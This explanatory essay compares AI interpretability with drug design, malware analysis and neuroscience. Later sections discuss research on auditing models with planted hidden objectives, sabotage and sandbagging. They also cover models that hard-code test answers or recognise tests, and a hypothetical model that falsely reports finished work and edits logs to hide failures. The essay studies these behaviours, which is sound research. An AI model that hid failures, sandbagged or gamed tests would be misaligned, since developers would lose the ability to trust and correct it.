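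Even a complete table might not help much with a tendency to lie if that tendency were spread over thousands of features, as the genetic influences on height are spread over thousands of places in the genome.

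## Structure-based drug design: how far a picture of a mechanism leads to a treatment

Sickle cell disease has about the simplest genetic cause possible, one wrong letter in one gene. Linus Pauling traced it to an abnormal protein in 1949. Seventy years later, US regulators approved the first drug that acts directly on that protein, and its maker withdrew it within five years. Drug designers often work from the kind of detailed picture of a mechanism that interpretability researchers want, so the record of drug design helps show how useful such a picture is.

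### From a protein's shape to a drug

Most drugs attach to a protein and change what it does. Structure-based drug design starts from that protein's shape, which researchers usually find by X-ray crystallography. They purify the protein, crystallize it and pass X-rays through the crystals. The way the X-rays scatter shows where the atoms are. Researchers then look for a pocket in the protein, often where it does its chemical work, and design a small molecule to fit it. Chemists make the molecule, test how tightly it binds, and take a new X-ray picture with the molecule in place. The picture may show empty space that a few more atoms could fill, so they change the molecule and repeat the process.

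Designers measure how tightly a drug binds its target protein with a number K, the concentration at which the drug occupies half the copies of the protein. At a concentration c, it occupies a share c/(c + K). If K is 10 units, the drug occupies half the copies at a concentration of 10. If the designers get K down to 1, it occupies 91% at the same concentration. Patients can then take less of the drug, so less of it attaches to other proteins.

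Pictures of proteins are now plentiful. Donkor, Pagare and colleagues (2023), in *X-ray crystallography and sickle cell disease drug discovery*, count over 203,000 structures in the public database, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. Donkor and colleagues also warn that a crystal holds a protein in one fixed shape, which may not be the shape that matters in the body.

### Captopril and the HIV drugs

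Structure-based drug design had its first great success, the blood pressure drug captopril, before anyone had a picture of its target, the enzyme ACE. ACE makes angiotensin II, a hormone that narrows blood vessels, by cutting two amino acids off the end of a longer chain. *Cardioprotective Role of Captopril* dates the drug's development to 1965, when researchers began separating the components of a Brazilian pit viper's venom. One group of these components blocked ACE. In the early 1970s doctors injected a venom peptide (a short chain of amino acids) into patients with high blood pressure, and their blood pressure fell. This showed that blocking ACE worked, but patients could not take the peptide as a pill.

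David Cushman and Miguel Ondetti, at the drug company Squibb, designed a drug to block ACE without knowing the enzyme's shape. Their guide was carboxypeptidase A, a digestive enzyme that also uses a zinc atom to cut the ends off proteins. *Discovery of Inhibitors of Insulin-Regulated Aminopeptidase as Cognitive Enhancers* explains that they started from a small molecule that blocks carboxypeptidase A. That enzyme removes one amino acid and ACE removes two, so they reasoned that a blocker for ACE should be about one amino acid longer. Their first attempt worked weakly. They then put a sulphur atom where the molecule touched the zinc and added a small side group, which produced captopril, about 14,000 times as potent. They published the design in 1977, and US regulators approved the drug in 1981, according to *Considerations for Docking of Selective Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitors*.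 Researchers did not publish the structure of human ACE until 2003.

HIV protease is the standard example of structure-based drug design. HIV makes several of its proteins as one long chain, and the protease cuts the chain into working parts. *Protein crystallography and drug discovery* recounts that in 1985 researchers noticed that part of the protease's sequence matched a known family of enzymes that includes the stomach enzyme pepsin. In 1988 another group disabled the protease and found that the virus could no longer infect cells. X-ray structures followed in 1989. The drug saquinavir was first described in 1990 and approved in 1995, about ten years after the sequence match.

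Accounts differ on how much the pictures contributed to that first drug. *HIV Protease* credits the crystal structures for saquinavir and its successors, while *Current and Novel Inhibitors of HIV Protease* traces saquinavir's design to the unusual places where the enzyme cuts. The second account seems more likely for saquinavir, because the drug appeared so soon after the structures. Structures clearly guided later drugs such as darunavir, approved in 2006, which copies the bonds visible in pictures of the enzyme.

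Even for HIV protease, a good fit between drug and target was not enough. Less than 4% of a dose of saquinavir reached the bloodstream, and the virus evolved versions of the protease that the drug bound poorly. Doctors got around resistance by giving several drugs at once. In the US, the death rate from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

### Sickle cell disease, from 1949 to 2024

Eaton (2019), in *Hemoglobin S polymerization and sickle cell disease*, describes a dinner in 1945 at which a doctor mentioned to the chemist Pauling that some patients' red blood cells bend into a sickle shape when they lack oxygen, and that oxygen prevents this. Pauling, who had worked on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, guessed at once that the patients' haemoglobin molecules were joining into long rods. He and his colleagues needed four years to find that sickle haemoglobin differs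 slightly from normal haemoglobin in electric charge.

In 1957 Vernon Ingram showed that sickle haemoglobin differs from normal haemoglobin by one amino acid, with valine in place of glutamic acid. Valine is oily and sits on the molecule's surface. When haemoglobin gives up its oxygen it changes shape and exposes an oily pocket, so the valine of one molecule can slot into the pocket of the next. The molecules build up into stiff fibres of 14 strands, which distort the red blood cell until it blocks small blood vessels. The blockages cause attacks of severe pain, called crises, and damage organs.

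In 1973 Max Perutz, who had shared a Nobel Prize for working out haemoglobin's structure, and his colleagues published an incorrect model of the fibres that showed them as hollow. Eaton, then an unknown young scientist, saw from a three-dimensional model that this structure left the changed amino acid facing outwards and touching nothing, so it could not explain why the mutation made the molecules stick together. He thinks the hollow fibre probably came from a bacterial contaminant.

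| Step | Year | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Pauling identifies abnormal haemoglobin | 1949 | |
| Ingram finds the changed amino acid | 1957 | 8 |
| Perutz's group publishes the shape of human haemoglobin without oxygen | 1963 | 6 |
| Warner Love's group solves a crystal of sickle haemoglobin | 1975 | 12 |
| Stuart Edelstein's group reconstructs the fibre | 1978 | 3 |
| US regulators approve hydroxyurea | 1998 | 20 |
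| US regulators approve voxelotor | 2019 | 21 |
| US regulators approve a gene-editing treatment | 2023 | 4 |
| Pfizer withdraws voxelotor | 2024 | 1 |

The American chemist Donald Abraham spent most of the 40 years from 1975 looking for a drug. Donkor and colleagues, two of whom worked in his field and one directly with him, describe what went wrong. The obvious plan was to plug the sticky spots, but they are too shallow to hold a drug tightly. Red cells also contain so much haemoglobin that a patient would need a huge dose. One existing drug, clofibrate, did bind to haemoglobin, but mostly in an unexpected place, where it made the protein release oxygen more easily, which helps fibres form.

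A better plan was to make haemoglobin hold on to its oxygen, because the oxygen-carrying form does not join the fibres. Vanillin, the flavouring, has this effect weakly. But the body broke down vanillin and most of its relatives too fast, and another promising compound, tucaresol, caused immune reactions. Abraham's group was wrong for about two decades about which form of haemoglobin these molecules bind to. Chemists at another company eventually made voxelotor, a relative of vanillin with an extra group of atoms that protects it from being broken down by the liver.

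Voxelotor did what its designers intended. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2025), haemoglobin rose by more than 1 gram per decilitre in 51.1% of patients on the drug and 6.5% of those on placebo. Regulators approved it on that evidence, assuming that patients with more haemoglobin would be better off.

A later trial tested whether voxelotor slowed blood flow in the brains of 236 children at risk of stroke, for whom fast flow is a warning sign. The drug did slow it, but eight children on voxelotor died, compared with two on placebo, and the children on voxelotor had 1.09 crises a year, compared with 0.48 on placebo. The difference in deaths alone could be due to chance. The difference in crises is less likely to be, because the uncertainty ranges for the two rates do not overlap. In a second trial, the drug healed no more leg ulcers than placebo did.

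Nobody has established why. Most of the children who died on the drug had infections, including malaria, and voxelotor had weakened immune responses in animals. More than 80% of the children lived in sub-Saharan Africa, so the risk may be lower elsewhere. Of two American studies without a placebo group, one found fewer crises after treatment and the other found slightly more. Pfizer withdrew the drug in September 2024, saying that its benefit no longer outweighed its risk. The European agency reached the same conclusion a year later.

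### The clue from newborn babies

The sickle cell treatments with the best evidence came from observations of patients rather than from haemoglobin's structure. In 1948, a year before Pauling's paper, the American doctor Janet Watson noticed that newborns with the disease have few sickled cells and suggested that fetal haemoglobin protected them. Babies make this form before birth and mostly stop in their first months. Eaton notes that people who inherit both the sickle gene and a trait that keeps fetal haemoglobin high have only mild disease.

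Hydroxyurea, an old cancer drug, makes the body produce more fetal haemoglobin. The gene-editing treatment Casgevy raises it more. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, use CRISPR to disable a switch that turns fetal haemoglobin off, leaving the sickle mutation as it is, and return the cells after chemotherapy. POZ reports that 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough had no severe crises for at least a year. The trial had no placebo group, but each of these patients had at least two severe crises a year before treatment, so the change is too large to be luck. Few of the roughly 20 million people with sickle cell disease can get the treatment, because it needs an advanced hospital.

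Basic research explains why diluting sickle haemoglobin works so well, but the explanation came after Watson's observation. Fibres form after a delay, and Eaton reports that this delay varies inversely with roughly the 30th power of the haemoglobin concentration. Lowering the concentration by 5% therefore makes the delay about 4.7 times as long (1/0.95³⁰), and most cells then get through the smallest vessels before they sickle.

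Scientists knew for certain that the mutation caused the disease, but they could not work out from that which change to haemoglobin would help patients. They could see the benefit of fetal haemoglobin in people who had it naturally.

### A quick success with vaccines

Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) is a common cause of serious lung infections in babies and old people. In the 1960s researchers tested a vaccine made from the killed virus. Most of the vaccinated infants who later caught RSV were hospitalized, and two died.

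Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) enters cells using a surface protein called F, which is loaded like a spring and snaps into a different shape during entry. In 2013 Jason McLellan, Barney Graham, Peter Kwong and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published the structure of F in its loaded shape. They saw that the most powerful antibodies attach to a part that disappears when the protein snaps. Later that year they added a chemical bridge and filled some internal gaps to keep F loaded, and the modified protein produced far stronger antibody responses in animals. US regulators approved two vaccines based on loaded F in 2023.

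Coronaviruses have a similar protein, the spike. By 2017 McLellan, Graham and others had shown that replacing two of its amino acids with proline, which is stiff, holds it in its loaded shape. Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used the two-proline change in vaccines that US regulators authorised that December. The Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine used a spike without this change and protected about 70% of people in early trials, compared with about 95% for the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines. The vaccines differed in other ways too, so the proline change explains at most part of the gap.

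These designers knew that they had the right target, because since 1998 doctors had been giving high-risk babies an antibody against F, which kept many of them out of hospital. They still needed to know the shape that the immune system should learn to recognise, and a structure shows this. The immune system then made the molecules that fit.

### Better molecules and better targets

Suppose a drug succeeds if and only if its target drives the disease and the molecule binds the target well, and that these two conditions are independent. If the chance that the target is right is 0.2, raising the chance of good binding from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of success only from 0.10 to 0.18. Even perfect binding could not raise it above 0.2. If the chance that the target is right is 0.9, the same improvement in binding raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.81.

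Drug approvals roughly fit this pattern. Between 1999 and 2008, US regulators approved 50 small-molecule drugs that worked in a new way. Researchers found 28 of them by phenotypic screening, which means testing compounds on cells or animals and keeping whatever helps, and 17 by starting from a chosen target. Among the 164 drugs that followed an earlier drug's approach, target-based methods produced 83 and phenotypic screening 30. Starting from a target worked best once someone had already shown that the target mattered.

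*The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014) disputes the first half of this. It covers five more years, which gave newer target-based projects time to finish, and finds that 78 of 113 drugs of a new type came from target-based work. But 33 of the 78 were biologics, such as antibodies, which the earlier count had listed separately. The two studies also classified some discoveries differently, so neither proportion is very reliable.

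Better tools have not made drug discovery cheaper overall. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, about an 80-fold fall. Over roughly the same period, the labour needed to work out a protein's structure had fallen at least a thousandfold. Tools are only one influence on the number of new drugs per dollar. For example, new drugs have to improve on good old ones, and regulators ask for more evidence than they did in 1950. The decline in new drugs per dollar seems to have stopped after about 2010.

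The strongest evidence that targets are the bottleneck comes from genetics. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) took 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease and checked whether human genetic studies linked the target's gene to a similar condition. They found a link for 2,166 pairings (7.3%). Drugs with this support were 2.6 times as likely to get from first human trials to the market, or 3.7 times when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene. The advantage grew with confidence that researchers had identified the right gene, but hardly depended on the size of the gene's effect.

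A gene variant is a kind of natural trial. If people born with a less active version of a protein get a disease less often, a drug that blocks the protein has a good chance of helping, even if no one has a picture of the protein. But most of the genetic links were discovered after the drug programmes had started, so the study does not show that choosing targets by genetics would make success 2.6 times as likely. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that single-gene evidence also predicted later successes, which offers some reassurance.

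### Drugs designed with AI

AI has made it easier to design molecules, so it should improve the second number in the illustration more than the first. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues collected early results for drugs that companies had discovered with AI. About 80–90% passed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, close to the usual rate. The phase 2 figure comes from only about ten drugs, so it could easily change.

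Trial results from 2025 were mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Recursion had used images of cells to pick out an existing compound for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. It dropped the drug in 2025 because longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

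The largest success was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill whose designers relied heavily on computer simulations of binding. In December 2025, Takeda announced that the drug had worked in two large phase 3 trials. Its target, a protein called TYK2, was already well established. People with certain variants of the TYK2 gene are less likely to get psoriasis, and regulators had approved another drug against the protein in 2022.

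### What a correct circuit leaves open

In interpretability, the circuit corresponds to the drug target, and an ablation or steering vector to the molecule. Once researchers have located a component of a network, they can silence it exactly, which pushes the second number in the illustration close to 1. But they may still have the wrong circuit for the behaviour they care about.

Suppose researchers correctly trace the circuit a model uses when someone asks whether it has finished a task. On 500 test prompts, silencing the circuit stops the model from falsely answering "yes". This shows that the circuit causes the false reports on those prompts, which is more than a crystal structure would show. But when the same model is working alone and a test fails, it may edit the log file to hide the failure without using that circuit. The picture of the circuit would still be accurate, but developers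 who silenced the circuit would not stop the model from hiding the failure.

Voxelotor raised haemoglobin levels as planned, and doctors discovered the problem with it by comparing crises and deaths with those in a placebo group. A developer's honesty benchmark could similarly improve while the model behaved worse on long tasks. To detect this, the developer would need to count cases of the bad behaviour itself, using a measure that does not depend on the circuit.

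Interpretability researchers could also look for something like genetic evidence. They could take 20 versions of a model from separate training runs, some of which fake test results more often than others, and see whether the circuit is stronger in the versions that fake more. This evidence would come from unplanned differences, as it did with the babies protected by fetal haemoglobin. Training that many versions would cost too much for the largest models, as with Naomi Saphra's comparisons of training runs.

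Editing a neural network avoids most of the obstacles that slowed drug development. An edit doesn't have to survive the liver or reach the right cells, problems that defeated vanillin and nearly defeated saquinavir. Researchers can test the edit on the model they intend to release, rather than on a stand-in such as a rat, and compare it with the unedited model on the same prompts. Every copy of the model will respond identically, whereas only half the patients on voxelotor had the intended rise in haemoglobin. An edit may still have side effects, such as damage to other abilities, but researchers can look for them before release. There may also be a counterpart to HIV's drug resistance, because a model that developers continue to train could regain the behaviour that the edit removed by another route.

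Many attempts can make up for a low chance of success on each. If each edit had the 0.18 chance of success in the illustration and the attempts were independent, 20 of them would give a 98% chance of at least one success. A drug company could never afford that many trials, but an interpretability team might run them in a week. The team would still have to tell which edit worked. It can do this for a behaviour that shows up in tests, but if the model hides the behaviour whenever it is tested, the team could have a working edit among the 20 without knowing which one it was.

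## The view that networks should be read like software: reverse engineering and malware analysis

Unlike drug designers, engineers who take apart unfamiliar software can copy a program exactly, run it as often as they like and change any part of it. They often have to work without the source code, so their job closely resembles mechanistic interpretability, and both are called reverse engineering. Security analysts use the same tools on malicious software but ask narrower questions, and their experience supports a different research strategy.

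### A network as a compiled program

Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the long string of numbers that a processor runs. In his 2022 essay, Olah compares a network's weights to the binary and its architecture to the processor. Activations correspond to the program's memory, and features to its variables, the pieces of memory that each hold one meaningful thing, such as a price. But networks have no source code. Training produces the weights directly from an objective, so researchers have to write a readable version that never existed before, as Olah explains in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

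Olah argues for reading a network, even though testing it is much easier, because there are so many possible inputs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^4,699 forms. Testing covers almost none of them, while the code is a finite description of what happens for all of them. Olah once favoured the reply that only realistic inputs matter, but he now thinks these also vary in too many ways, since almost any object could enter a photograph from any side.

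To understand a line of code such as y = x + 5, a reader has to know what x and y stand for, and a binary contains no names. The analyst may even have to work out where one variable ends and the next begins. This is easier because processors handle memory in bytes, so most bytes hold a single thing. Olah thinks functions such as ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, similarly encourage features to line up with neurons. Superposition often prevents this, and researchers then have to find another way to divide the activations into meaningful units, which he calls an interpretable basis. He considers finding this basis more important than modularity. A program written as one giant function would be hard to read, but he finds the idea of a program without meaningful variables "terrifying".

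Olah suspects that any interesting network is harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, though he admits that he knows little about reverse-engineering ordinary software. He is encouraged that people have often understood large binaries. But analysts usually read only the parts that bear on their question, so their success is weak evidence that anyone could read a whole model.

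### How an analyst reads a binary

Suppose a binary contains the bytes 83 C0 05. A disassembler translates them as "add 5 to eax", a small storage slot in the processor. The analyst then maps the program's control flow, which is the order in which instructions can run, including any branches. A decompiler turns the result into approximate source code, perhaps y = x + 5. If x comes from a shopping basket and y goes to the payment screen, the 5 is probably a delivery charge. To check, the analyst runs the program under a debugger, which can pause it at any instruction, and changes x to see whether the bill changes.

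| Step | What it gives the analyst of a program | Nearest equivalent for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Disassembly | The processor's instructions | Unnecessary, because researchers already know every operation |
| Control flow | A map of the routes the program can take | None for all inputs; for one prompt, a map of which features influenced which |
| Decompilation | Approximate source code | None for a whole language model; traced circuits cover small parts |
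| Naming variables | The meaning of each piece of memory | Probes, sparse autoencoders and automatic labelling |
| Running under observation | Evidence of what the code does | Recording activations, ablation and steering |

Of the reverse engineer's techniques, running a program under observation has the closest counterpart in interpretability, and tracing control flow has one of the weakest. A software analyst can ignore a routine that never runs, but in a standard language model every token passes through every layer. Decompilation has worked on a small scale. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in the 1990s that extracted simple formal machines, with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, from small recurrent networks. Naming features is becoming more systematic. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in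 Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that treats each proposed name for a feature as a hypothesis, tests it and revises it.

Analysts also benefit because human programmers divide their work into modules and reuse well-known libraries. An analyst can often recognise a standard encryption routine from a table of 256 fixed numbers, without working through its code. Networks have few parts that are as easy to recognise. The best candidate is the induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Olah reports that induction heads form in a short period of training and leave a visible bump in the training curve of every sufficiently deep transformer he has seen.

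Criminals often scramble their programs to make them unreadable. A scrambled program usually has to unscramble itself before it can run, so analysts let it do that and copy the result from memory. A network may never unscramble itself. Researchers have shown that very small networks can do useful computation while their features remain in superposition.

### What malware analysts look for

An analyst examining suspected malware, or malicious software, needs to know whether it is harmful, how it spreads and how to stop it, which doesn't require explaining the whole program. The easiest method is to match a signature, a sequence of bytes or a fingerprint of the whole file that identifies malware someone has already caught. Changing one byte of a file changes its fingerprint, so analysts also run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer, and record what the files do. They read the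 code when these methods leave questions unanswered.

All three methods have rough equivalents in AI safety. A probe resembles a signature, because it recognises patterns like those in the examples researchers already have. Trying to provoke a model into misbehaving resembles running malware in a sandbox, and tracing a single circuit resembles targeted reading of code.

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 machines and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British analyst, noticed that the worm sent a request to an unregistered web address. He registered it for about $10, mainly to track infections. The worm shut down whenever it got a response from the address, so registering it stopped most of the spread within hours, which he had not expected. This did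 not recover any encrypted files, and altered versions of the worm appeared within days.

Analysts took months to work out the purpose of Stuxnet, a worm that a Belarusian security company found in June 2010. They soon saw that it altered Siemens industrial controllers, but only those attached to certain equipment. In November, after a tip from a Dutch expert on industrial networks, analysts at Symantec matched two numbers in the code to motor drives made by a Finnish and an Iranian company. The worm acted only on drives running at between 807 and 1,210 cycles a second, which fits centrifuges that enrich uranium. The analysts could already read the worm's instructions, but they had lacked knowledge of the equipment. Similarly, a researcher who correctly traces a circuit in a neural network may also need facts from outside the network to know what the circuit is for.

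XZ Utils is a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and its code is public. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of its maintainer and then hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and found a back door that would have let its owner run commands on affected computers. It had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few stable ones.

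Freund had not been looking for a back door, and people who could have read the files had missed it. The case shows that investigating a small oddity can reveal a hidden flaw, but it is weaker evidence that this usually happens, because nobody knows how many similar back doors remain unnoticed.

### What undecidability rules out

In 1984 the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, then spreads if the verdict is "harmless" and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". Either verdict would be wrong. Henry Rice's more general theorem, published in 1953, covers any question about what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a certain word. Unless the answer is the same for every program, no procedure can answer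 the question correctly for all of them.

These theorems are about procedures that must work on every possible program. Someone can still settle the question for a particular program, or build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" or raises false alarms. In 2009, researchers in Australia announced a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof and the tools for it took about 20 person-years.

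The theorems don't cover a network that reads a prompt of limited length and writes an answer of limited length, because someone could in principle try every prompt. There are 10^4,699 prompts, far too many to try in practice. The theorems do apply to a model that can run code and store unlimited notes, because it is closer to a general program. Even then, they only rule out a method that works for all models, and a developer needs an answer about one.

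### Searching for a planted objective

The closest test of this approach on networks is the auditing game, a blind search for a planted flaw. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported the game that Amodei describes, whose target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases included adding chocolate to recipes and not advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. Auditors had to find the motive that linked these habits.

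*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. A developer auditing its own model would have that data. But the data in this case included documents that described the motive, and a motive that arose in ordinary training might not be described there.

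People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an agent won the same game in 13% of runs, and pooling findings from many runs raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. However, the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that a sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the invented study, so it may have worked mostly as a way to search for those documents.

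Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool built by training one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the better the description. Without any training data to search, agents with this tool found the hidden motive in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other methods. The choice of layer also mattered, because a version trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

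With many independent runs, at least one would probably succeed. Auditors of a real model would still have to identify the correct report, much as a team that tries many edits on a hidden behaviour has to tell which one worked.

Other auditing games have had mixed results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Claude trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who reviewed its results identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent alone caught only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the clear evidence in individual ones. The researcher found that evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations, much as a malware analyst would. However, the saboteurs had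 not been trained to hide. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where models did hide their abilities, auditors classified only one of five correctly, and two of five after gaining more access.

*AuditBench* is the broadest comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. A run succeeded if any of the auditing agent's ten final guesses was right. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the models, by having a second model write varied text for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it slightly on models trained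 more strongly against confessing.

Agents also missed evidence they already had. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Like the numbers in Stuxnet's code, the features were useful only to someone who guessed what they were for.

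How researchers plant a flaw affects how easily others find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They made sure the models showed each quirk about equally often, but a tool could still do well on one model and badly on another. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's normal training, which is more realistic.

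*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tests a method for finding planted objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional brand of mousse. The method subtracts what a dictionary built from other models can explain and looks for features in the remainder. The paper reports that the right feature ranked first in all six runs. However, the researchers ranked features by comparing prompts that triggered the objective with prompts that didn't, so they already knew which prompts triggered it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to naturally occurring ones.

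### Narrow questions and missing specifications

The malware approach helped explain an unintended flaw in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, descriptions of the model's activations identified the user as, for example, a Russian speaker long before the model replied. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples. Like Freund, they started from odd behaviour, looked inside the system to answer one question about it, and confirmed the answer with separate evidence.

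Barez and colleagues likewise discuss combining evidence from inside a model with tests of its behaviour, and list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. Olah has a much broader long-term aim, which is to show that in every possible situation a model "will never deliberately do X", by establishing that no feature contributes to doing X deliberately. That requires a complete list of features, including any that activate extremely rarely, and he acknowledges that researchers are very far from having one.

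The seL4 proof was possible because the kernel had a precise specification to check against, which no analyst has for an AI model. Developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but in ordinary language that leaves much to judgement. In the game that Treutlein and colleagues ran, an AI grader looking for subtle sabotage also flagged some answers from the harmless models, because honest mistakes can look like sabotage. If a model omits an important clause from a contract summary, reading the circuit responsible may not settle whether it did anything wrong. Freund did not have this problem, because a compression tool has no legitimate reason to interfere with logins.

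Some harms are obvious without a specification, such as malware encrypting a hospital's records. For less obvious cases, software testers can partly make up for the lack of a specification by running two versions of a program on the same inputs and investigating every difference. AI developers could likewise compare a model with its predecessor, or its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

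Comparing tests with real use matters because some malware behaves differently in a sandbox. Hutchins thought WannaCry's request to an unregistered web address was probably a check for a sandbox, since many sandboxes answer every request. Anthropic found signs that Claude recognised a test in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of tests of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, though it never said so in the destructive-action tests. The figure for ordinary conversations was under 1%. The researchers consider these numbers useful for comparing situations, but not as estimates of how often a model actually recognises a test.

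Comparing versions can also miss a flaw they share. If a model and its predecessor both learned to flatter users from the same training data, they would flatter in the same places, and the comparison would show no difference.

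## Does access to every part of a network remove the main obstacle?

Interpretability researchers can read every part of a network, as software analysts can with a program. Neuroscientists have never been able to do this with a brain. This difference weakens neuroscience as a warning if brain research was slow mainly because nobody could see most of what was happening. In that case, interpretability should go much faster.

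### What researchers can see

Chris Olah made this case in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which lists reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. One reason, that networks are easy to edit, is about control, and the others are about access. He wrote the access reasons with image classifiers in mind, and some apply better than others to today's language models.

Researchers can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. This is still true of large models, but they produce so much data that researchers have to work with samples. The open model Llama 3 70B has about 2.3 million neurons, and recording all of them takes about 4.6 megabytes per token, or 4.6 petabytes for a billion tokens.

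Researchers also know the strength of every connection in an artificial network, which a wiring map of a brain would not show. Olah thought a patient reader could work out a network's algorithms directly from its weights. That is harder in a language model, because the weights alone don't determine which words influence which. For each prompt, attention heads calculate anew how much information moves from one word to another.

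Image classifiers apply the same neuron at every position in a picture. Olah estimated that this cuts the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct neurons in those layers, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but they still have millions of distinct neurons, far too many for people to study one by one.

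Researchers studying language models have mostly lost another advantage, the ability to construct an input that shows what a neuron detects. In an image model, a neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear or just fur. Researchers can start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the neuron responds strongly, and whatever appears in the picture is there because it excited the neuron. Words cannot be adjusted gradually the way pixels can. Searches for text that excites a neuron tend to produce gibberish, so researchers mostly collect natural examples, which leave the ambiguity Olah wanted to avoid.

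Finally, researchers can all study the same network. Olah and his collaborators knew that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars, and Olah could recognise by eye the neurons a colleague elsewhere had used in an artwork. The same is possible with GPT-2 and other open models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, so outsiders cannot check a finding about Claude on Claude itself.

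### A chip that engineers already understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked what neuroscience's methods would achieve if data were unlimited. They tried them on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run video games, and Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of one animal.

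Engineers already have a good explanation of the chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether any method would lead them towards this description.

| Method | What it found | How it fell short |
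|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several "types" with different roles | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Lesions (disabling one transistor at a time) | Transistors that only one game needs | Those transistors do general jobs, such as adding |
| Tuning curves (activity against screen brightness) | A few transistors that track brightness closely | None of the five examples shown controls brightness directly |
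| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination overall | Brains show the same pattern, and it says little about function |
| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
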